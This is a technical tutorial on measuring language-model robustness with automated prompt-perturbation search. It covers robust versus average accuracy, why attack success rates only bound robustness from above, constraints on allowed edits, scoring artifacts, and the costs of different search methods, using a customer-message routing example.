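# Measuring the robustness of language models with automated prompt-perturbation search

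## What a perturbation search measures

A perturbation search automatically tests how robust a language model is, meaning how well its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should make no difference, such as a typo or a synonym. A program edits an input, checks how the model's output changes, keeps the edits that bring the output closer to a failure, and repeats the process from those edits.

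Suppose a phone company uses a language model to send customer messages to billing, technical support or sales. The model rightly sends "Please correct the amount on my last invoice" to billing, but sends the same message to technical support when "fix" replaces "correct". The error only causes a delay, but if the company's test set contains only the first wording, the accuracy figure won't reflect it. Real classifiers can also change their answer when one word is replaced by another of similar meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier (a model that labels reviews as positive or negative) that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of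 a film review whose label changed from negative to positive when "discovered" replaced "found" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

The edit is called a perturbation, and the model being tested is the target model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a list of numbers. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Its gradient is the rate at which the loss would change for a small change in each of the input's numbers, so a search can use it to estimate, with little computation, which token to swap. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training. A search with that access is called white-box. A black-box search uses only the model's outputs, which sometimes include probabilities and sometimes are just the final text.

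Most of the literature calls the search an attack, the target a victim, and an input that causes a failure an adversarial example. These terms don't imply malice, and they apply even when a company tests its own message router.

### The four parts of a test

TextAttack is a software library, and Morris and colleagues built it on the idea that every such test has four separable parts. For the message router they might be these:

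- The goal function decides whether the search has succeeded. Here, success means any department other than billing.
- The transformation produces edited inputs, for instance by swapping a word for one from a thesaurus.
- The constraints rule out edits that change too much. They might demand the same part of speech and allow at most two changed words.
- The search method picks which of the remaining edits to try, and in what order.

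A survey from the following year, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), adopted the same scheme.

The transformation and constraints together define the search space, the set of edited inputs that the test allows. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that an input with W words and T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions. A twelve-word message with four synonyms per word has about 244 million. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median is 10^31. These tests need a search because nobody can try every version.

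The goal function returns only yes or no, which gives little guidance to a search that has not yet succeeded. The search therefore works on an objective, a score that it can improve by degrees. Yoo and colleagues use one minus the probability of the correct label. If a synonym lowers the router's probability for billing from 0.95 to 0.60, the objective rises from 0.05 to 0.40, but the message still goes to billing, so the search has made progress without finding a failure. Whatever decides whether the model has failed is called the judge. For a classifier, the judge only has to compare two labels. For a model that writes free text, the judge may be a rule, a second model or a person, and any of them can be wrong.

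The four-part scheme leaves out how long the search may run. Yoo and colleagues treat this search budget, which they count in queries to the target model, as a separate element. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) limits its search to 200 queries when generating training examples and allows 2,000 for evaluation. The allowed edits are the same in both cases, but the longer search has more chances to find a failure.

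Changing these parts can greatly change the result. Morris and colleagues ran five published searches on one sentiment classifier that scored 77.30% on unedited text. Its accuracy fell to 64.57% under the mildest search and 2.23% under the harshest. The searches differ in search space as well as search method, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. But they do show that "accuracy under attack" always depends on the search as well as the model.

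Researchers have filled in the four parts differently. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to choose single-character swaps in news stories. The classifier mislabelled 8.27% of unedited stories, and the search had a success rate of 98.16%. A series of word-substitution searches followed between 2018 and 2020, many of them black-box, with synonyms from thesauruses, word embeddings or other language models. AutoPrompt (2020) instead used gradient-guided search to find extra tokens that would get a pretrained model to perform a task, such as labelling sentiment or recalling a fact. Greedy coordinate gradient (2023) applied a related procedure to chat models, adding a string of tokens to the prompt and scoring a batch of candidate swaps in every round. HotFlip altered a few letters in ways a reader would excuse, while the later searches could add text that no person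 would write.

### Average case and worst case

The phone company might want to know how the router does in the average case, meaning how often it fails on the messages customers ordinarily send. It might also want to know about the worst case, meaning whether any reasonable rewording of a given message makes the router fail. A model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

Let x be a test item and S(x) the set of its allowed versions, including the unedited one. Let c(x′) be 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. Average-case accuracy draws versions at random from some distribution q over the allowed edits:

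$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x)}\,[\,c(x')\,]$$

Robust accuracy replaces the inner average with a minimum:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} c(x')\Big]$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every allowed version, so a single failure among 244 million makes it 0. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines an equivalent measure for image classifiers as the expected value, over the data, of the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of each input. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, robust accuracy is one minus that risk. The paper distinguishes this risk from the worst loss over all possible inputs, a much more demanding measure. Even a robust accuracy of 100% applies only to the neighbourhoods of the test items.

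Many published figures fall somewhere between the two formulas. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply a fixed list of edits, with no search, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits such as typos and stray spaces cost Claude Opus 4.5 about 6.5 points of accuracy and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, about 9.3 (both are 2025 models). For each benchmark, these figures take the single kind of edit that lowers the overall score most. That is milder than it sounds. Suppose that, out of ten items, typos break the first two and extra spaces break the next two. Either edit alone costs 20 points, yet four items have a damaging edit, so robust accuracy is 40 points down. In general,

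$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{e} c(e(x))\Big] \;\le\; \min_{e}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,c(e(x))\,]$$

where e runs over the kinds of edit. The left side picks the worst edit separately for each item, and the right side picks one for the whole benchmark.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, records a model's lowest score on each item across a fixed set of transformations. It leaves out adaptive searches on the ground that they need too many queries. Rewording alone can still produce a wide gap between worst-case and best-case performance. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compares equivalent wordings of each query and puts the worst-case performance of Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, at 9.38%, with the best case 45.48 points higher.

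The worst case is not always the right thing to measure. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training image classifiers against worst-case perturbations can be too conservative, and propose robustness to most perturbations instead of all. For a router that handles ordinary customer messages, a similar measure may be closer to what the company cares about. The worst case matters more when a single wrong answer has serious consequences, or when users have a reason to keep rewording a message until they get the answer they want.

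### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is what worst-case testing is after, but what a search usually reports is an attack success rate (ASR). For n test items and a budget B,

$$\text{ASR}_B = \frac{\text{items for which the search finds a failure within } B}{n}$$

The ASR depends on the search used and its budget, neither of which appears in the definition of robust accuracy. One minus the ASR is therefore not the same as the model's robustness, although *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) notes that work on generating adversarial examples had treated it that way.

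A search that finds a failure is more conclusive than one that finds none. An allowed message that the router sends to the wrong department proves that the model can fail on that item. If the search finds no such message, either no damaging edit exists or the search missed it, and the result doesn't show which. A search tries only some members of S(x), so the minimum it finds can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

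Suppose the router handles ten unedited messages correctly, and each message has 200 allowed rewordings. No rewording of six of the messages causes the router to misroute them, but exactly one rewording of each of the other four does. A search finds two of those four rewordings.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all rewordings | 1,996 of 2,000 | 99.8% |
| Accuracy after the search (1 − ASR) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
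| True robust accuracy | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A longer search might lower the 80% to 70% or 60%, but not below that. The tester can't tell from the search's output how much more the figure could fall.

The attack success rate (ASR) that a search measures can be far below the true rate. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on BERT, an early language model, classifying Yelp reviews. Every method used the same search space, which consisted of synonyms from the WordNet database with constraints on meaning and grammar. A quick method that swaps words in random order had an ASR of 53.9%, at an average of 118 queries per success. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of edited texts and recombines them, reached 74.9% at nearly 29,000 queries. Since the allowed edits were the same, the true rate is at least 74.9%. A tester who ran only the quick method would have overstated the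 model's robustness by at least 21 percentage points.

When the search space is small enough, checking every member shows exactly what a search missed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for classifiers they had trained on failures found by HotFlip. One short sentence in their data has 2,951 variants with up to three typos from neighbouring keys. Their character-level sentiment classifier scored 74.9% when HotFlip searched for damaging typos, but 25.8% when they tried every allowed typo. The two figures were 76.8% and 74.6% for a word-level sentiment classifier, and 85.5% and 81.6% for a character-level news classifier. The HotFlip scores alone did not show which of the three was far too high. The gap has been even larger for image classifiers. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger search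 to reduce one defence's score from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%.

A search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound helps where one is available. Jia and colleagues paired their search with a certificate, a proof that no allowed edit can change the answer. For their best model, the search gave 75.0% and the certificate 74.2%, which places robust accuracy within a range of less than one percentage point. For a similar model trained on randomly edited examples, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, and robust accuracy could be anywhere between them.

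All this assumes that the failures a search counts are real. If the search swaps "correct" for "cancel" in the invoice message, the customer is asking for something else, and sending the message to another department may be right. Counting that as a failure can push the measured figure below the true robust accuracy, in which case it is no longer an upper bound. A judge that mistakes correct answers for failures can have the same effect. So can random sampling, because the model would sometimes have misrouted the unedited message too. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and acknowledge that they cannot separate this variation from the effect of their edits.

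## Deciding which input changes count

Replacing "correct" with "cancel" changes what the customer wants, so a tester would rule it out. Other edits are harder to judge. A customer might type "corect", describe a holiday for three sentences before mentioning the invoice, or ask someone to "look at" the amount if they have time. Before running any search, the tester has to decide which of these edits the router should handle, because only failures on those edits count against the model.

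### Kinds of edit

Romanou and colleagues group edits by the part of the prompt that changes: single words, added context, characters padded around the text, or the whole wording. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, instead choose kinds of rewriting that imitate what users do. The main kinds look like this for the phone company's router:

| Edit | Example | Situation it stands for |
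|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Please corect the amuont on my last invoice" | Hasty typing |
| Synonyms | "fix" in place of "correct" | Customers with different vocabularies |
| Paraphrase | "My last bill is wrong. Can you put it right?" | Different people asking for the same thing |
| Format | The list of departments in a new order, or quotation marks around the message | A developer rewriting the prompt template |
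| Irrelevant text | Three sentences about a holiday before the request | Long emails and pasted conversations |
| Free token strings | A run of unrelated word fragments after the request | Someone trying to make the router fail |

Free token strings are the least relevant to ordinary use, because no customer writes one by accident. They matter if someone would benefit from a wrong answer and doesn't care how the message looks.

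The amount of editing matters as well as the kind, so a result for typos means little without the typo rate. By default, Romanou and colleagues give every word a 50% chance of a typo. Their setting for extra spaces has a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces after each character, so a 200-character question gains about twenty gaps. Few customers make this many typing errors. When the researchers varied the amount for two open models, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, while extra spaces and new lines around the prompt did little harm at most levels.

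### How fast the space grows

A ten-word message with five substitutes per word has 60,466,175 variants, by the formula given earlier, (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each.

A limit on the number of changed words shrinks this dramatically. If at most k words may change, the number of variants is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{W}{j}\, T^{j}$$

because there are $\binom{W}{j}$ ways to pick which j words change and T^j ways to fill them. For the same ten-word message, allowing one change gives 50 variants, and allowing two gives 1,175. A tester can try all of those and report the exact robust accuracy for that space, with no need for a search.

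Allowing any string of tokens makes the search space very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens. Combining kinds of edit also enlarges the space. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested Qwen3-8B on them. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than any single edit, and reversing the order of two edits could give quite different results.

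### Keeping the right answer the same

With millions of variants, nobody can check by hand that each one still has the same right answer. Searches use automatic constraints instead. The usual ones for synonyms are these:

- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one.
- The two words must have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Cosine similarity measures this, and equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
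- The whole edited text must have an embedding close to the original's, according to a model that encodes sentences.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested how well such constraints work. They took two published searches that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4. Earlier studies had often asked people only whether the original and edited texts were "similar", which Morris and colleagues thought too lenient, since two sentences that differ by one word can mean different things.

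In one example, TextFooler edited a review that praised a film's makers for delivering a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the edited version, they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each replacement is the same part of speech as the original word. The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and the search recorded a success, although a human reader might well have changed the label too.

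An automatic grammar checker also found more errors after editing in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of real and edited film-review sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints. They used human ratings to set new thresholds, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. They also rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. They attacked BERT, trained separately for each dataset. The SNLI and MNLI datasets, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, have no meaning ratings.

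| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | none | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | none | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Most of the drop in success rate came from the similarity thresholds; removing the grammar check alone barely changed the rate. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to this sort of search when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar.

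The lower figures may not be accurate either. A strict threshold removes bad substitutions that the loose search counted as failures, but it can also miss real failures, because it rejects good substitutions whose embeddings happen to lie further apart. "Fix" and "correct", for example, might fail a threshold of 0.9 and still be interchangeable in the invoice message. Even when the average rating is above 4, some individual edits may be rated well below 4. The practical remedy is to have people check a sample of the successful edits, and to report how many they reject.

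A change to the input has to leave the right answer the same, which is not quite the same as preserving meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label. With the router, changing "my March invoice" to "my last invoice" can change the meaning, but the message still belongs with billing.

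Romanou and colleagues count an edit as acceptable if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of edit, and it found only five (0.2%) that broke the rule. Some of the damaging edits were easy to miss, such as splitting the words in "greater than" or deleting a small word like "of" from a statement about quantities.

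Three human annotators checked a smaller sample, and their results suggest that more than 0.2% of the edits were damaging. They judged whether each edit was damaging, yes or no, and agreed 89.2% of the time. Whenever they disagreed, at least one of them had answered yes, so they must have marked at least several percent of the edits as damaging. If they were right, some of the models' lost accuracy came from questions that the edits had left without a clear answer.

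An edit can be harmless in one task and destructive in another. Romanou and colleagues also tried word-level edits on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Llama 3.3-70B's score fell from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models often copied the stray spaces into their code. A reader can ignore a space in the middle of a word, but a space in the middle of a variable name stops the program from running, even if its logic is right.

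### What fixed sets of edits find

Many studies of recent models apply a fixed list of edits instead of searching for them. An early example for large language models is *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark that Romanou and colleagues describe as combining structural and stylistic edits from earlier work. The 2024 worst-prompt study, the source of the Llama-2-70B-chat figures above, used a language model to paraphrase each query. It argued that the worst score is more informative than the average and treated the worst score as a lower bound on what the model can do. That bound holds only for the paraphrases in the set, because another paraphrase could score lower.

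Brittlebench, a benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, covers more kinds of edits. The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy across its six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Runs of extra spaces in the text | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Common short words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
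| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| New lines around the prompt | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Spaces around the prompt | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Emotional phrase added | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Paraphrase, new sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |
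| Paraphrase, new words | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Paraphrase, no rules | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Damage to the question's spelling and spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most, while paraphrasing barely lowered it. GPT-5 lost about five points on average to paraphrasing, but the loss varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for its worst paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language. Human paraphrases might lower scores more. Adding blank space around the prompt raised Claude's score by 1.5 points, so losses of one or two points elsewhere in the table are hard to interpret.

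Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the edit. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

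The difficulty term is large when the model gets some questions right under every edit and others wrong under every edit. The wording term is large when the model gets the same question right under some edits and wrong under others. Brittleness is the wording term's share of the total.

If the router handles two messages correctly in every wording, a third in none, and a fourth in half of its wordings, the total variance is 0.234. Wording contributes 0.0625 of that, so brittleness is 27%. In Brittlebench, brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks.

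The share can be misleading as a measure of robustness. If an update to the router fixes the third message completely and doesn't change the fourth, wording still contributes 0.0625, but the total falls to 0.109. Brittleness then doubles to 57%, even though the router has improved and no message has become more fragile. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the high brittleness on MMLU and GPQA, where they think many models have reached a similar level. They also note that harsher edits would raise brittleness, and that random variation between runs is counted as an effect of wording.

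Xie and colleagues studied open-ended requests instead of multiple-choice questions. They took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with irrelevant background, two in a different style, two with vaguer wording and two with typos and other noise. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less. A straight line relating the two accounts for 70% of the variation, and they call this relationship a scaling law.

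Much of that relationship may come from the arithmetic. If ten of an instruction's answers score 90 and one scores 35, the single bad answer lowers the average to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. Another problem is that the scoring instructions required the judge to give different scores to answers that differed even subtly, so some of the measured spread would have appeared even if the answers had been equally good.

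Another reason to doubt the vaguer variants is that the judge compared every answer with the original request, even though the rewriting model was told to make the task seem "less strict and more open-ended". A model could therefore lose marks for following the looser wording. For a claim about robustness, those variants belong in a separate count.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, studied the prompts that developers write. They used 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates that set the same task with different wording, framing or order of answer options. They removed by hand any templates that changed the task, such as some that turned sentence completion into topic classification. They then trained four open models of up to 8 billion parameters with several methods meant to reduce their sensitivity to wording, and compared the best and worst templates for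 each dataset.

The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance. Llama 3.2-1B, trained in the ordinary way on one template per dataset, scored 0.629 with the best template and 0.210 with the worst on a measure of word overlap with the expected answer. Training on several templates, but only one in each batch, raised the worst score to 0.363 and left the best almost unchanged at 0.634. Two methods that add a penalty when equivalent prompts produce different results inside the model or in its output mostly did no better. These are small models, and Sadrieh and Štefánik leave open whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

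### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A model might reply "the second option" and be marked wrong because the scoring program accepts only "B". Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without using a written answer. A new template can change the result under either method without changing the answer the model would give a user.

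They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and compared these methods with a language-model judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored answers by comparing option probabilities. The standard deviation was 0.28 with that method and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A good enough fixed rule could match the judge. For mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

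This is strong evidence against taking large swings at face value when the scoring is rigid. But the human check by Hua and colleagues shows that wording still affects individual answers. People graded the replies to 300 questions under all twelve templates, and for 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues interpret these results as stability, because the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of the questions and the graders' verdicts were consistent overall.

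Both readings can be correct, because they concern different quantities. Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 of a four-question test correctly under one template, and questions 2, 3 and 4 under another. Its accuracy is 75% both times, so the standard deviation is zero, but its robust accuracy is 50%, because it answers only questions 2 and 3 correctly under both templates. The stable average may be enough for someone choosing between models on a benchmark. Robust accuracy matters more when a model routes customer messages, because a customer whose message goes to the wrong department isn't helped by the model routing someone else's correctly.

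A model judge is also sensitive to how its own instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeated each instruction to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement more than repeating it did on all four tasks, and the difference was by far the largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts led to the same majority preference on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for another, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

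These findings matter more for Xie and colleagues' scores out of 100 than for Hua and colleagues' results. Checking a reply against a known answer is a much narrower task than rating its quality, and Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge figures hardly changed when they repeated the test with a different judge.

A lenient scoring rule can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored their models a second time, checking only whether the right option was more probable than the others. For Qwen3-8B with ordinary training, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank from 0.337 to 0.073. They argue that the right option can remain slightly more probable while the text the model writes changes a great deal. The test should score that text if users will read it.

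Brittlebench's results may include some of the effect that Hua and colleagues describe, because the benchmark extracts each answer from a tag that the model has to write. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces then lowered the score by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the same three edits in the main results. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently, so scoring may not explain the whole difference. A tester can find out how much scoring matters for a particular model by reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

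### Matching the edits to the claim

The tester should first write down the claim to be tested, such as "the router still picks the right department when customers word their messages differently". The test should then allow every edit that those customers could plausibly make without changing the right answer, and no others.

A test of robustness to ordinary customers' messages should use typos at the rate found in real messages, along with synonyms and paraphrases that people have checked. If the claim is that developers can safely rewrite the prompt, the test should vary the template and leave the customer's message alone. A claim about people who want the router to fail requires testing a much wider range of changes, including free token strings. That test shouldn't require grammatical or natural wording unless something in the system enforces it. Morris and colleagues make the same point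 with two examples. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs it to read well, but someone distributing an illegal PDF may not care if readers can see that the file has been altered.

A result for one space carries over to another only in limited ways. If every edit in a small space is also in a larger one, robust accuracy on the larger space can't be higher than on the smaller one. A router that handles every typo correctly may still fail on paraphrases or on a string of word fragments. A proof that the router never fails in the larger space would also cover the smaller one. But a search that finds no failure in the larger space doesn't rule out failures in the smaller one, because it may have tried only strings that no customer would type.

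## How the search finds damaging changes

After the tester decides which edits to allow, the search method selects which of them to try on the model. The simplest methods need only the model's scores. Gradient-based methods are most useful when the test allows any token at any position, because scoring every possible swap in every round would take too long.

### Two rounds of greedy search

The message "Please check my latest invoice" belongs with billing. Suppose the test allows two substitutes for each of three words, which gives 26 edited versions. The objective is again one minus the probability of billing, and the unedited message scores 0.06. The scores in this example are invented.

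Greedy search scores every version that differs from the current text by one word, keeps the one with the highest score, and starts again from there.

| Edit | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "check" → "review" | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| "check" → "verify" | 0.15 | **0.62** |
| "latest" → "last" | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| "latest" → "newest" | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| "invoice" → "bill" | 0.05 | not tried |
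| "invoice" → "statement" | **0.31** | already in place |

In the first round, substituting "statement" raises the score most. Billing still has a probability of 0.69, so the message goes to the right department. The second round starts from "Please check my latest statement" and tries the four edits to the other two words. Substituting "verify" lowers billing's probability to 0.38, and if technical support has 0.50, the router sends "Please verify my latest statement" to the wrong department. The search stops after 11 queries: one for the original message, six in the first round and four in the second.

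Greedy search never scored the other 16 versions. "Please review my latest bill" might also fail, but the search dropped "bill" in the first round because that word alone lowers the score. If every version with "statement" had been harmless, the search would have reported no failure for this message.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several texts after each round. With a beam width of two, it would keep the versions with "statement" and "verify" and extend both. It would still drop the version with "bill", and each round after the first would take about twice as much computation.

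Greedy search needs many queries on long texts because it goes through every word again in each round. Word-importance ranking goes through the words once, deleting each in turn and noting how much the score changes. The program then tries substitutes, starting with the word whose deletion changed the score most. If "invoice" ranks first and "check" second, the search finds the same failure in eight queries instead of 11.

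The program can also rank words by the effect of replacing each one with a placeholder for an unknown word or, if it has the model's weights, by the size of the gradient at each word. PWWS combines the placeholder's effect with the gain from the word's best substitute, so it has to score the substitutes for every word before it starts replacing words.

Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation both keep a population of edited texts. In each round, the genetic algorithm replaces one randomly chosen word in each text with its best substitute, then mixes words from pairs of texts, favouring those with high scores. Particle swarm optimisation mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best version reached by any text in the population.

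Yoo and colleagues give the rate at which each method's computation grows, in terms of the number of words (W), the number of substitutes per word (T), the beam width (b), the population size (p) and the number of rounds (g).

| Method | Queries grow with | 100 words, 5 substitutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | W × T | 500 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 50,000 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 400,000 |
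| Genetic, p = 60, g = 20 | g × p × T | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm, p = 60, g = 20 | g × p × W × T | 600,000 |

The last column gives the numerical values of the formulas, which leave out constant factors and are for a search that runs to the end. A search that succeeds after changing three words takes far less computation.

### The search space can matter more than the algorithm

Researchers who proposed a new search method often also changed which edits were allowed. To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues ran the same methods with three fixed sets of allowed edits, called search spaces. The first takes substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours among word embeddings, the second from HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning, and the third from WordNet. All three require the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited text to have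 a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original text. The first also requires a similarity of 0.9 between the substitute and the original word.

They also had to correct the population-based methods. The original versions could combine two texts that met the constraints into one that didn't, which gave these methods a larger search space than the others.

These are the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per success.

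| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 95.0% (10,766) | 65.9% (5,033) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Ranking by placeholder | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
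| Ranking by PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

In the first space, the success rate ranges from 29.9% to 47.2%, although the method with the most queries uses over 300 times as many as the one with the fewest. Changing the space affects the success rate much more than changing the method. Every method's success rate is at least 42 percentage points higher in HowNet than in the embedding space, while the largest gap between two methods in the same space is about 24 points. Even swapping words in random order succeeds more often in HowNet than particle swarm does in the embedding space. Comparing a weak method on HowNet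 with a strong one on embedding neighbours could therefore easily rank them the wrong way round.

HowNet seems to offer far more substitutes per word than the embedding space. Greedy search used over four times as many queries with HowNet, even though it changed a smaller share of the words. Nobody rated whether these edits kept the reviews' meaning, and human ratings of TextFooler's edits showed that automatic constraints often let bad substitutions through. The 93.2% may therefore partly reflect edited reviews that a reader would also have labelled differently.

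The choice of method affects success rates less on short texts. On single sentences from film reviews, success rates in the embedding space ranged from 17.0% to 21.8%, while the average number of queries ranged from 12 to 2,413. Across all their tests, Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm needed about 6.3 times as many queries as beam search of width eight (excluding one outlier) and succeeded only 1.2% more often. The genetic algorithm did worse, using more queries than the same beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and achieving a higher success rate in only one.

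The query averages cover only the items on which a search succeeded. A stronger search also succeeds on harder items, which take more queries, so comparing the averages overstates how many extra queries it needs on the easy ones. Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods at the same query budget. On both kinds of review, the ranking methods did better with small budgets, and greedy and beam search did better with larger ones. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word ranking for longer texts when time is short.

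Slower searches can also produce smaller edits. On reviews where every method succeeded in the embedding space, beam search of width eight changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 8.2% for random order. Smaller edits are easier to defend as harmless, so a tester may prefer beam search even when a faster method finds nearly as many failures.

### Searching for harder versions of a problem

The same methods work on current language models, but choosing the objective is harder. A model that writes out the solution to a maths problem gives a final answer that is right or wrong, with no label probabilities to guide the search.

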